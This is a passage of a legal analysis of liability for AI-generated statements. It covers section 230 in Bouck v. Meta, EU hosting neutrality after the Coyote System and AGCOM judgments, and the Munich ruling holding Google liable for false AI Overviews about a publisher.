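*Bouck v. Meta* tested the rule on generative AI. The plaintiffs were investors who had seen Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which financial celebrities appeared to endorse investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist with no apparent connection to the group. The advertisements led to WhatsApp chats, where fraudsters recommended shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. In January 2025 the share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days, while the fraudsters' partners sold from a secret holding of 240 million shares. The price then fell to 15 cents. The investors put their losses at over $300 million and sued Meta, which owns all three services.

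The investors' case depended on three tools that Meta offers advertisers. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg described them in his order of 24 March 2026, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces at length. Flexible Format selects images and a layout. Dynamic Creative combines pictures, text and other elements for each viewer. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to change the advertisement itself. It can replace a background, write different text for different audiences, and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

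Seeborg also relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool repeated the journalist's wording and added lines, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a user's prompt, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

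This defeated immunity only at the motion to dismiss, an early stage when the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Meta also had the burden of showing that section 230 applied. The investors therefore only had to raise a plausible factual dispute over whether Meta had contributed materially to the fraud. They had not yet proved that Advantage+ Creative wrote any false statement they had read.

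That gap could have mattered at trial. In his later June order, Seeborg identified the crucial falsehood as the claim that celebrities endorsed the groups. The material contribution test would favour Meta if the scammers supplied that claim and Meta's software only changed the background or added a button, but it would favour the investors if the software wrote false promises that helped to persuade them.

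Seeborg considered the investors' allegations stronger than those in *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, had sued over cryptocurrency advertisements that falsely used his image. A passage quoted in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, on Eric Goldman's blog, shows that the judge thought Forrest had not clearly explained how Meta's tools worked. The judge still found a factual dispute, because Forrest alleged that Meta had "active involvement" in how the advertisements looked and who saw them. The investors in *Bouck* had a more specific theory, that Meta's software had written some of the words in the advertisements.

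Without immunity, Meta still had its ordinary defences. Aiding and abetting fraud requires knowledge of the fraud, and Meta replied that largely automated systems had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called the reply "confounding". He thought the advertisements were so ridiculous that a jury could infer knowledge from their passing review. Rebecca Tushnet objected on her blog, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), that this reasoning penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, wanted a more careful treatment of when a machine "knows" something. Their criticism is persuasive, because software can process a sentence without anyone at the company learning what it means.

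Judge Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) on other grounds on 11 June 2026. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA) bars large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities. The investors' case fell under that ban because they argued that Meta had helped to create the false statements. They may refile under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts that they will, because such claims are hard to plead. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits against Meta for the same reason. *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reported appeals in August.

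The dismissal left Seeborg's view of section 230 in place, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges. An appeals court may take a long time to reach the question. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026 that companies must wait until a case ends before they appeal a loss on section 230.

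### Whether ranking is the platform's own speech

On the same day as the March *Bouck* order, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Scammers had run advertisements using the names and photographs of financial professionals, who sued Meta for promoting the advertisements to likely victims. Their complaint did not allege that Meta had helped write the advertisements. Seeborg held that Meta's delivery algorithms only facilitated the scammers' communication and that section 230 barred most of the claims. He dismissed the rest because the complaint did not support them.

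Courts disagree about this treatment of ranking. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to her. The Supreme Court had recently written that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts. The Third Circuit inferred from this that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and that section 230 did not cover them.

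In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court declined to follow *Anderson*. Survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket argued that several platforms' algorithms had drawn the gunman into racist material. The court held, by three votes to two, that recommending content is part of publishing it, so section 230 barred the claims. The majority added that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations if they were the platforms' own speech.

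The New York majority's reading fits the statute better. A newspaper editor's choice of letters expresses the editor's judgment, but other people still wrote the letters. Section 230 would protect very little publishing if selecting a text made the publisher its author. *Anderson* may also have limited application to retrieval, because the Third Circuit stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video. The retailer's customer, however, asked about the supplier, and the search firm looked for pages in response.

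### Arguments over generated text

A model's answer raises a harder problem than ranking because it contains new sentences. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing about *Bouck*, argue that section 230 should still apply because the output depends on the user's request and the tool works the same way whether that request is honest or fraudulent. Retrieval strengthens their argument, since the facts in an answer may come entirely from other people's pages. The statute also expressly refers to software that digests or translates content. If companies risked a lawsuit over every summary of an unflattering article, they might stop their assistants from answering questions about named people or businesses.

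The main reply is that a tool can treat every user alike and still write the sentence that does the harm. Software that digests content helps a company qualify as an interactive computer service, but the company must also show that someone else provided the information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting content and would not be protected. The case was not about AI, and his remark is not binding.

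Immunity for invented statements would also leave the injured person with nobody to sue. Someone who loses to a platform under section 230 can usually still sue the person who wrote the post, even if that person is hard to find. When a model invents a criminal conviction in response to an innocent question, no other person wrote the statement. This is a strong reason to deny immunity for fabrications, but it is weaker when the model repeats a newspaper's error and the newspaper remains liable.

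Baran and colleagues also worry about calling Meta the "creator" of an advertisement rather than a contributor. They argue that a contributor is usually liable only if it knew about the wrong, while a creator can face direct claims, such as false advertising, that may not require knowledge or intent. A claimant would still have to prove falsity and commercial harm, so they go too far in suggesting that it would be enough to show that Meta's tool generated the advertisement. The two labels have the same effect on immunity, because the statute covers responsibility "in whole or in part".

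Goldman objects more broadly that publishing is never passive. Publishers gather material, choose what to include, arrange it and seek readers for it. If courts give immunity only to passive services, they take it away from the publishers that section 230 was written for. This is a good argument against *Anderson*, and against the court's reliance in *Forrest* on Meta's "active involvement". It has less force against the material contribution test in *Henderson*, which protects a service however active it is, provided that it doesn't introduce what makes the content unlawful.

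### Quotations and summaries of retrieved pages

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a court convicted the supplier of fraud, and the assistant quotes the sentence and names the newspaper. Section 230 would probably protect the companies behind the assistant from a defamation claim, because the newspaper provided the false statement. Under *Zeran*, they would keep that protection even after the supplier complained. The supplier could still sue the newspaper.

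A verbatim quotation can still mislead, for example if the article correctly reported a conviction and added that an appeal court had overturned it, but the assistant quoted only the first part. *O'Kroley* is of little help here because Google did not create the misleading passage. The omission is closer to Public Data's removal of the outcomes from McBride's record.

A faithful summary of the newspaper's false report is the most uncertain case. Under the material contribution test, the companies should keep their immunity, because the summary is false only where the article was. But courts derived that test from the word "development", and the statute also covers "creation", which Richardson expressly left aside in *Henderson*. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to exclude any new model output from section 230 and protect only verbatim copying. On that reading, a company would lose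 its immunity if its model changed "was convicted of fraud" to "has a fraud conviction", even though the change does no harm. *Bouck* doesn't require this result, because Seeborg was considering false promises that a tool had allegedly added. A court could follow his decision and still protect an accurate paraphrase.

If the summary adds or omits the damaging fact, immunity should fail. In the purchasing example, the register shows a charge that prosecutors dropped, but the model reports a conviction, which is close to the facts of *Henderson*. If the register contains no charge and the model invents one, the output resembles the fabricated addresses that Garland said section 230 would not protect. Immunity should also fail if a semantic cache returns a stored accusation against a different supplier.

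To apply this test, a court must compare the answer with the text the model received. A missing log of that text could hurt the defendant more than the supplier because, as Seeborg noted in *Suddeth*, section 230 is a defence that the company has to establish. Without the retrieved text, the company may be unable to show that the falsehood came from someone else.

The comparison can show that the error arose inside the AI system, but not which company is responsible for it. The register firm supplied an accurate record. The retailer might argue that it is also immune, because section 230 protects users of a service and the model company was the "other" content provider. None of these rulings concerned such an arrangement. The argument would be much weaker if the retailer had given the model a standing instruction to describe every criminal charge as a conviction.

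## The Coyote System judgment and the neutral host in EU law

Section 230 is an American defence, so if the supplier sued in a European Union country, the companies behind the assistant would turn to the exemptions for conduits, caches and hosts in the Digital Services Act. These apply to most kinds of unlawful content, so they are relevant to both the false accusation and the newspaper's copied paragraphs. A company must also stay neutral, and it can lose its exemption by knowing or controlling what its users supply, even if it wrote none of it. In June 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a company can exercise such control through an algorithm it set up in advance.

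### The three exemptions

All three exemptions concern information provided by a "recipient of the service", meaning someone who uses it.

Article 4 covers mere conduits, including services that only give access to a network. Much as under the American rule, a conduit must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents, and it may keep a copy only as long as reasonably necessary for the transmission.

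Article 5 covers caching for other users who request the same information. Its conditions on modification, access, updating and usage data closely resemble those of the American caching rule. The service must also remove its copy promptly once it knows that the original has gone offline or that a court or public authority has ordered its removal.

Article 6 covers hosting, which means storing information at a user's request. A host is exempt from liability if it does not know about illegal content, or if it acts quickly to remove or block the content once it finds out. In a claim for damages, a host must also act quickly once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A complaint therefore matters much more under Article 6 than under section 230, where AOL kept its immunity after Zeran had warned it.

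Recital 18 explains the limits of these exemptions. (Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret its articles.) A service loses its exemption if it plays an active role that gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the information. The exemptions also don't cover information that the service provides. An AI company may therefore fail to qualify because the information is its own, or because it did not stay neutral towards information from others.

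### Neutrality before Coyote System

The Court of Justice developed the idea of a neutral role under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which contained almost the same exemptions. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and other companies complained that Google let advertisers buy their trade marks as keywords. The Court held that Google's advertising service could count as hosting. Neither matching keywords to search terms automatically nor charging for the advertisements showed that Google knew of or controlled them. But a national court should consider whether Google had helped to write the advertisements or choose the keywords. On that reasoning, Meta would struggle to claim neutrality for advertising text written by its generative tool.

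*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) concerned unauthorised sales of cosmetics. eBay could store sellers' offers, set its terms and charge fees without losing the exemption. But if eBay helped a seller by optimising how an offer looked or by promoting it, eBay played an active role for that offer.

The Court took a more lenient view of automated recommendations in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), two copyright disputes about a video platform and a file-hosting service. It held that YouTube did not have specific knowledge of illegal videos merely because its software indexed uploads, offered a search function and recommended videos to suit each user. Recital 22 of the Digital Services Act repeats this. The Court also held that searching for illegal uploads does not in itself remove the liability exemption, and Article 7 of the Act now covers this point.

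These rulings left open whether an algorithm that processes everyone's content in the same way could give a company control over it.

### Coyote's traffic reports

Coyote System is a French company whose navigation service warns drivers about traffic events, including police checks. French law allows the authorities to ban such services from passing on reports of particular checks within a limited area for no more than 12 hours. Coyote asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree that set up these bans. It argued, among other things, that they would force it to monitor everything its users sent. EU law prohibits general monitoring duties only for companies covered by its liability exemptions, so the Court of Justice had to consider whether Coyote was a host. The Court heard the case together with one about age checks on pornographic websites, which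 raised different questions.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, described how the service works in a non-binding opinion. A driver reports an event by pressing an icon for one of several preset categories, and can add a message or photograph. The report goes to all users immediately, without any check. Other drivers can press another icon to dispute it. Coyote's algorithm combines overlapping reports and deletes those that enough drivers have disputed. Coyote argued that its users therefore "generate, classify, modify and remove reports from start to finish".

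Szpunar disagreed. Apart from the initial report, he wrote, Coyote did not pass on drivers' information in its original form. Its algorithm combined the reports into a single picture of the traffic, and this new "information layer" was the service's main product. In his view this was not hosting, because nobody could identify the individual contributions in the result and because the algorithm could override a driver's decision to publish a report. Even if it was hosting, he argued, Coyote controlled the information because it had programmed the criteria for deciding which reports were credible. He would have treated a service differently if its algorithm indexed and recommended content "without removing or hiding other content".

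The Grand Chamber, the panel of judges that hears the Court's most important cases, gave judgment on 16 June 2026. It treated knowledge and control as separate grounds, either of which excludes a company from the hosting exemption. A company can therefore control information that nobody working there has seen. If its algorithm sets in advance the conditions for broadcasting users' information, it doesn't matter that the company never promotes, changes or deletes anything afterwards.

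Merely categorising and indexing information to make it easier to find does not amount to control. A company goes beyond this if its algorithm decides whether users' information is broadcast, on what terms and with what priority, and does so "in the interest of the operator or its service". A month later, the Court repeated this test in its *AGCOM* judgment, which kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) reproduces in full.

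A company that exercises such control also loses the protection against general monitoring duties. Losing it made little difference to the French bans. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court thought the bans could apply to Coyote even as a host, because each concerned defined information that software could block automatically.

The Court left it to the Council of State to assess whether Coyote's algorithm amounted to control, as De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* points out. The Court did not adopt Szpunar's idea of a new information layer. This matters for AI systems because the Court's test concerns how a company distributes existing information, whereas Szpunar's reasoning also covers turning that information into something new, as a model does when it writes an answer.

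### Knowledge and personal data

The Court applied the knowledge ground in *AGCOM v Google Ireland* on 16 July 2026. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling websites in breach of Italian law, and ordered it to remove 630 videos. Their creator belonged to a programme in which Google shares advertising revenue. Before accepting a channel, Google examined its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and details such as titles and descriptions.

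The Court held that this examination, whether carried out by people or software, gave Google specific knowledge of the channel's essential content. Google could not rely on the exemption, even though it had not checked every video. By contrast, a platform that discovers an illegal video by chance or through a complaint stays neutral, because the hosting rule expressly lets it keep the exemption by removing the video. The Italian court still had to verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel's main theme was gambling, according to *Multimedia platforms* (2026), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

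EFF, an American digital rights organisation, objects that the Court inferred knowledge of illegal content from a review of eligibility. The objection is not very strong on these facts, since a review of the channel's theme would have revealed the gambling. It would be stronger in the purchasing example if the search firm reviewed a newspaper's website before agreeing to share revenue with it. The firm would learn that the site covers business crime, but not that one report about the supplier is false. If courts extended *AGCOM* to such agreements, the firm could still lose its exemption for the site's pages.

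Data protection law also limits the exemptions. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, an unknown person had used a Romanian online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Russmedia, the operator, removed the advertisement after a complaint, but it had already spread to other websites. According to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), the Court classed Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers, meaning that they shared responsibility for the woman's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The hosting exemption could not relieve Russmedia of its duties under that law.

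The GDPR protects people, not companies. If the assistant told the customer that the supplier's director had a fraud conviction, the director might have a data protection claim that the hosting exemption would not defeat. It is less clear how far the duties in Russmedia apply to other services, because the case concerned a marketplace advertisement containing data about a person's sex life, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Verfassungsblog (2025) noted soon after the judgment that some groups were already reading it broadly and others narrowly.

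### Competing readings of the control test

Lawyers disagree about how many services will lose the hosting exemption after *Coyote System*. *EU*, a commentary by the international law firm Linklaters, argues that the Court removed the exemption in all but very limited situations, and that using any automatic recommendation or moderation system could now be enough to lose it. On this reading, most large platforms could lose the exemption, because they all decide which posts to show and in what order.

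Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* gives a narrower reading of the judgment. The Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overruling it, so basic recommendations should remain compatible with neutrality. A company would lose the exemption only if its algorithm determined distribution in the company's own interest. De Bandt also treats the company's interest as decisive.

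That phrase may be too weak to support the narrow reading. An algorithm can act in the interest of "the operator or its service" simply by making the service more useful, which is why companies build ranking software. The phrase is also missing from the press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Information society services* (2026). *YouTube and Cyando* does not settle the matter either. EFF, which opposes the broad reading, concedes that the earlier case mainly concerned knowledge of illegal content. Control is now a separate ground, so a platform can lose the exemption even if it lacks that knowledge.

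*AGCOM* is better support for the narrow reading. YouTube ranks and recommends videos throughout its service, so on the broad reading the Court could have refused the exemption for that reason alone. Instead, it examined the partner programme in detail and explained how a video platform can keep its exemption after a complaint. That explanation would have little purpose if every platform that ranks content had already lost its protection. The inference is not conclusive, because the Italian court had asked only about the partner programme.

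EFF argues that the Court should have required control of the content itself, so that a company loses the exemption only if it makes a user's information its own. It points out that when lawmakers negotiated the Digital Services Act, they rejected proposals to remove the exemption from platforms that optimise or promote content. The Act also regulates recommendation systems in detail, which suggests that it treats them as a normal part of an intermediary's work.

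Both judgments applied the old directive, so a company could argue they do not govern the newer Act. The Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* suggests that, if so, the alarm would look exaggerated. Linklaters sees no obvious reason for a different result under the Act, because recital 18 also refers to knowledge or control, but it accepts that the Act's additional duties might persuade the Court to give platforms more protection in return. Until the Court rules on this, a company whose software decides which information people see cannot safely assume it is a host.

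### Whether a chatbot can be an intermediary

These disputes concern services that distribute what users post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it may not be an intermediary. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), by Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, reviews the arguments. It followed investigations into illegal content produced by Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. The European Commission could act against X under the Digital Services Act, but not necessarily against Grok.

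The main textual argument for including chatbots is that the Act's definition of a search engine covers services that return results in any format. Some scholars conclude that a system such as ChatGPT already qualifies when it searches the web and summarises what it finds. Others call it a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, although a platform must spread its users' information to the public, which a private chat does not do.

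Bassini and Palumbo also make a practical argument for applying the Digital Services Act to chatbots. That Act requires the largest intermediaries to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The EU's AI Act has similar duties for the most capable models, but these do not fully cover the finished product, including its user interface. It would be odd, they argue, for the Digital Services Act to cover a chatbot inside a social network but not the same kind of chatbot on its own website. In exchange for the Digital Services Act's duties, chatbot companies would receive its hosting exemption, which would spare them strict liability (liability without fault) for text they cannot fully predict.

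The main argument against Bassini and Palumbo's proposal is that the exemptions cover information provided by users, while a chatbot's user provides only the prompt. On this view, a company that creates content is a content provider, not an intermediary. They acknowledge this difficulty but consider their proposal a pragmatic solution.

They argue more convincingly for regulating chatbots than for exempting them from liability. A company can have a search engine's duties without being exempt for every sentence on its site, since recital 18 excludes information the company itself provides. The retailer's customer asked whether the supplier was reliable but did not provide the accusation of fraud. Losing the exemption would not automatically make the company strictly liable, because national law decides whether the supplier must prove fault.

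The hosting rule also works poorly for generated answers. A host can respond to a complaint by deleting the stored post, but a chatbot company may have no stored post to delete, and its model could generate the same accusation the next day in different words. To prevent this, the company would have to change how the system answers, which suggests more control than a neutral host has.

Some functions of a chatbot can still qualify. If users upload files or publish their own text through the service, the company may be a host for that material. The text of an answer is closest to user information when the user supplied nearly all of it, for example by asking for a correction of spelling mistakes in a letter. (Copyright law raises a separate question about who reproduces an article in an answer, which is at issue in *Like Company v Google*.)

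### Retrieval ranking and passive tool servers

Retrieval is closer to the services in these cases, because the search firm sends the model extracts that other people wrote. But the firm may struggle to qualify as a host, because hosting means storing information at a user's request, and the newspaper may never have asked the firm to store its pages. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service but doesn't specify which exemption covers it.

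If a court treated the firm as a host, the control test would be the next obstacle. The ranking software determines which pages reach the model, in what order, and how much of each is included. This closely matches the Court's description of control, so on the broad reading of *Coyote System* the firm would probably lose the exemption.

On the narrow reading, the result would depend on the ranking criteria. In *Google France*, Advocate General Poiares Maduro argued that a search engine is neutral if it ranks websites by their relevance to the user's search terms, not by its own interest in a particular site. The Court did not expressly adopt that criterion at the time, but its reference in *Coyote System* to the operator's interest is similar. A firm that ranks pages only by relevance could therefore argue that it is improving access to them, but this argument would be much weaker for a firm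 that favours publishers with which it shares revenue.

Even relevance ranking has a stronger effect in an AI system than on an ordinary search page. A person who sees ten links can look for more, but if the search firm sends the model only five extracts, the customer cannot tell that a sixth page reported a successful appeal against the conviction. Szpunar distinguished recommending some content from hiding the rest, and the sixth page is effectively hidden from this customer.

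Companies other than the search firm may also have control. The retailer also determines what the model can read if it restricts the search to a few named websites, as does the orchestrator firm if its software discards some of the extracts. The control test applies to each company's own role, so one company's choices do not make another neutral or active.

A passive tool server, which returns stored records on request, has a better claim to neutrality. Suppose the retailer keeps its own supplier files on the register firm's server, and the tool returns a file when the assistant sends its reference number. The firm stores what its customer provided and does not rank or rewrite it. If a file contains a false accusation, the firm should be exempt from liability as a host unless it learns of the accusation and fails to act. Under the Model Context Protocol, the firm need not receive the question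 put to the assistant, so it is unlikely to learn of the accusation from the conversation.

If the server instead forwards requests to the official company register and returns the records unchanged, it resembles a conduit. The firm would still have to show that the information came from a user of its service, and a register with no relationship to the firm might not count as one. If the firm compiled the records itself, as Public Data did in the American case, it is providing its own information and cannot rely on any of the exemptions.

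Searching by name instead of by number makes the server slightly less passive, but *Google France* suggests that an automatic match between words is not control, and finding a record by a company's name is close to indexing. The firm's position is weaker if its software compares several records, scores their reliability and returns only one. The firm could reduce this risk by returning every match with its registration number and leaving the choice to the orchestrator or the model.

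## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The EU exemptions leave national courts to decide who made a statement and whether it was unlawful. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided both questions for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's software writes and places above its search results. It held that two false overviews about a publishing group were Google's own statements. The ruling is preliminary, and a full trial may still follow. In such urgent proceedings, claimants only have to make their facts credible, for instance with a sworn statement.

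### Two publishers and a search for "scam"

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. The parent runs an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, payment demands to customers who had already paid, and frequent changes of name, and ended with advice for victims. Six days later the same search produced a second overview, which added that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place.

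Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different business. The article did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that business. Google's software had apparently treated two sets of companies as one.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

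### Why the overview was Google's own statement

German law lets a company demand a court order against false statements that damage its reputation. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant was at fault, according to the official German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026). The defendant's duties depend on whether it is a direct infringer, which causes the harm by its own conduct, or an indirect infringer, which contributes to harm that somebody else causes. Search engines usually count as indirect infringers and have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer because it merely displayed other people's information automatically.

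The court took its test from a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Under that ruling, a search engine operator is a direct infringer if it adopts the content of pages as its own, but not if it only makes them findable. Courts decide this by asking whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content, and they should be cautious about concluding so.

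Two features of the overviews persuaded the Munich judges. Google's software had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure, starting with a "Yes" that endorsed the accusation. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The judges attributed these claims to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms.

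The first feature would cover almost any fluent AI summary, while the second covers only unsupported claims. The overviews had both, so the court did not have to decide whether the first alone would be enough. It also did not have to decide which company was responsible, because Google ran the search index, the software that wrote the text and the page that displayed it. In the purchasing example, by contrast, the retailer offers the assistant but another company controls the model.

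The judges also refused Google the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, because it had done more than host content. They ruled nineteen days before *Coyote System*, so they did not apply the Court of Justice's control test. Because the Act lets courts order even an exempt host to stop an infringement, the refusal would matter more if the publishers later sued for damages.

### Why the rules for search engines did not apply

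In its 2018 ruling, the Federal Court of Justice gave two reasons for treating search engines leniently. People cannot use the internet sensibly without them, and an operator cannot investigate a disputed page because it has no contact with the author. The Munich court found neither reason convincing for AI Overviews. Ordinary links already make the mass of information online usable, so the overviews are only a convenience. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it draws on.

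A 2013 ruling on autocomplete was closer to this case. Google had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who searched for the founder of a food supplement company. The Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because its program had formed the connections between the words, but that Google generally had to act only once it learned of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an overview went considerably further than autocomplete, because it gives the user an answer rather than only suggesting a question.

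The 2013 case shows that a company can be the author of automated content and still be entitled to a warning before it becomes liable. The Munich court considered whether this could apply to AI Overviews but did not decide, because the publishers had warned Google twice. It rejected Google's view that a warning counts only if the violation is obvious. The judges reasoned that this view might leave an injured company with no remedy. The company could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, since they never made the accusation, and Google could ignore any complaint that required a careful check. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint could affect search companies more than the finding on authorship.

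Courts in England and Australia had also protected search engines, but for reasons that apply poorly to AI-written summaries. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a provider of distance-learning courses sued over forum posts that called its courses a scam, and over extracts from those posts in Google's results. Mr Justice Eady, in the English High Court, held that Google had not published the extracts, because a user had chosen the search terms, software had responded without human input, and Google had merely helped the user find the words. An AI Overview involves no human input either, so that part of his reasoning would favour Google. But the extracts repeated the forum's words, whereas no one outside Google had accused the Munich publishers of belonging to the other business.

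*Google v Defteros* (2022) concerned a link to a newspaper article about George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer who had represented people involved in the city's gangland killings. The High Court of Australia held, by five votes to two, that Google had not published the article by linking to it, even after Defteros complained. The link helped people reach the article but did not communicate its contents. Since the search result itself did not defame Defteros, the court did not decide what happens when the defamatory sentence is on Google's own page.

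### Earlier German rulings on automated statements

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment for Oxford's law faculty, Vetrugno (2026) writes that the falsehood in the Munich case was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. But two other German courts had already reasoned similarly.

In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel ruled on a website that compiled company profiles from official announcements. Its software had attached an announcement to the wrong company, so the profile reported that the authorities were about to delete a solvent business from the register for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that the process was fully automatic, but the court treated it as a direct infringer because it had deliberately chosen to publish through such software. This answers the argument from *Metropolitan* that no human was involved. It is also relevant to the purchasing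 example, where the register tool might return the record of another company with a similar name. However, the Kiel operator published the profiles itself, while the register firm only sends records to the assistant.

In September 2025, the German campaigning association Campact obtained an interim order from the Regional Court of Hamburg against Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded Campact. The court held that xAI had adopted the claim as its own because the post appeared on Grok's account. This case was easier than the Munich one because the account posted publicly under the product's name, with no list of search results around the post.

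### Links and warnings

Google argued that the links in an overview show users where the information comes from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court answered that the links could not show the source of claims that were missing from the linked pages. It added that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page, and to short website previews that make sense on their own. The judges also noted that an overview would be of little use if people had to check every link.

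This does not settle what effect a prominent warning would have. The judges stressed that the overviews gave no hint that their content might be unreliable, so Google was relying on what users supposedly already knew. A clear notice beside the text would remove that point, but the invented connection would still have no source. A general notice under every answer also doesn't show readers which sentence to doubt. A more useful warning would describe the weakness in the particular answer, for example that two companies have similar names and the article may be about the other one.

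Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court took a very different view of what users understand. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and conversational AI Mode used protected brand names when listing cheap imitations. The court rejected the claim. It held that an average user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results. The links and previews made this clear, in the court's view, but users would understand it even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. The court also held that Google doesn't have to distance itself from the content.

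The two outcomes can be reconciled. Trade mark law required the perfume company to show that Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is a different test from authorship in defamation. The overviews in the Berlin case also summarised comparisons that sellers had made on their websites, while the Munich overviews added a connection that nobody had made. But the courts disagree about control. The Berlin judges thought Google did not steer the content, because the answer depended on what others had published, while the Munich judges emphasised that only Google could influence the algorithms.

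Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction between intermediaries and content providers. That approach works for a summary that follows its sources, but it doesn't fit the Munich overviews well, because an intermediary must have received the information from someone.

### The order, the costs and the appeal

The Munich court prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or, failing that, the detention of Google's managers. The order also applies outside Germany.

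The publishers did not win on every point. They failed to show that it was false to link them with a particular debt collector, and the judges did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true. Another claim they objected to did not appear in either overview. The court therefore ordered Google to pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher to pay 10%.

Google argued that there was nothing left to prohibit because the disputed overviews had disappeared. The judges replied that its algorithms might produce the claims again and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Deleting the old texts is therefore not enough to comply with the order.

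The court's treatment of free speech is less satisfying. It classed the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. It accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. The court therefore held Google responsible for the overview as its own statement, while hardly treating the opinion in it as Google's when considering protection. The result did not depend on this reasoning, because the opinion rested on false facts and would have deserved less protection even if a person had written it.

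*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google said it would appeal. The ruling was not final then, and there appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

### Damages claims in the United States

American law could lead to a similar result on authorship. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that Google would have no section 230 immunity for the invented accusation. He expects a temporary injunction would be harder to obtain than in Germany. Most American defamation claims are for damages, which require the claimant to prove fault. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, while a private person usually has to show only negligence.

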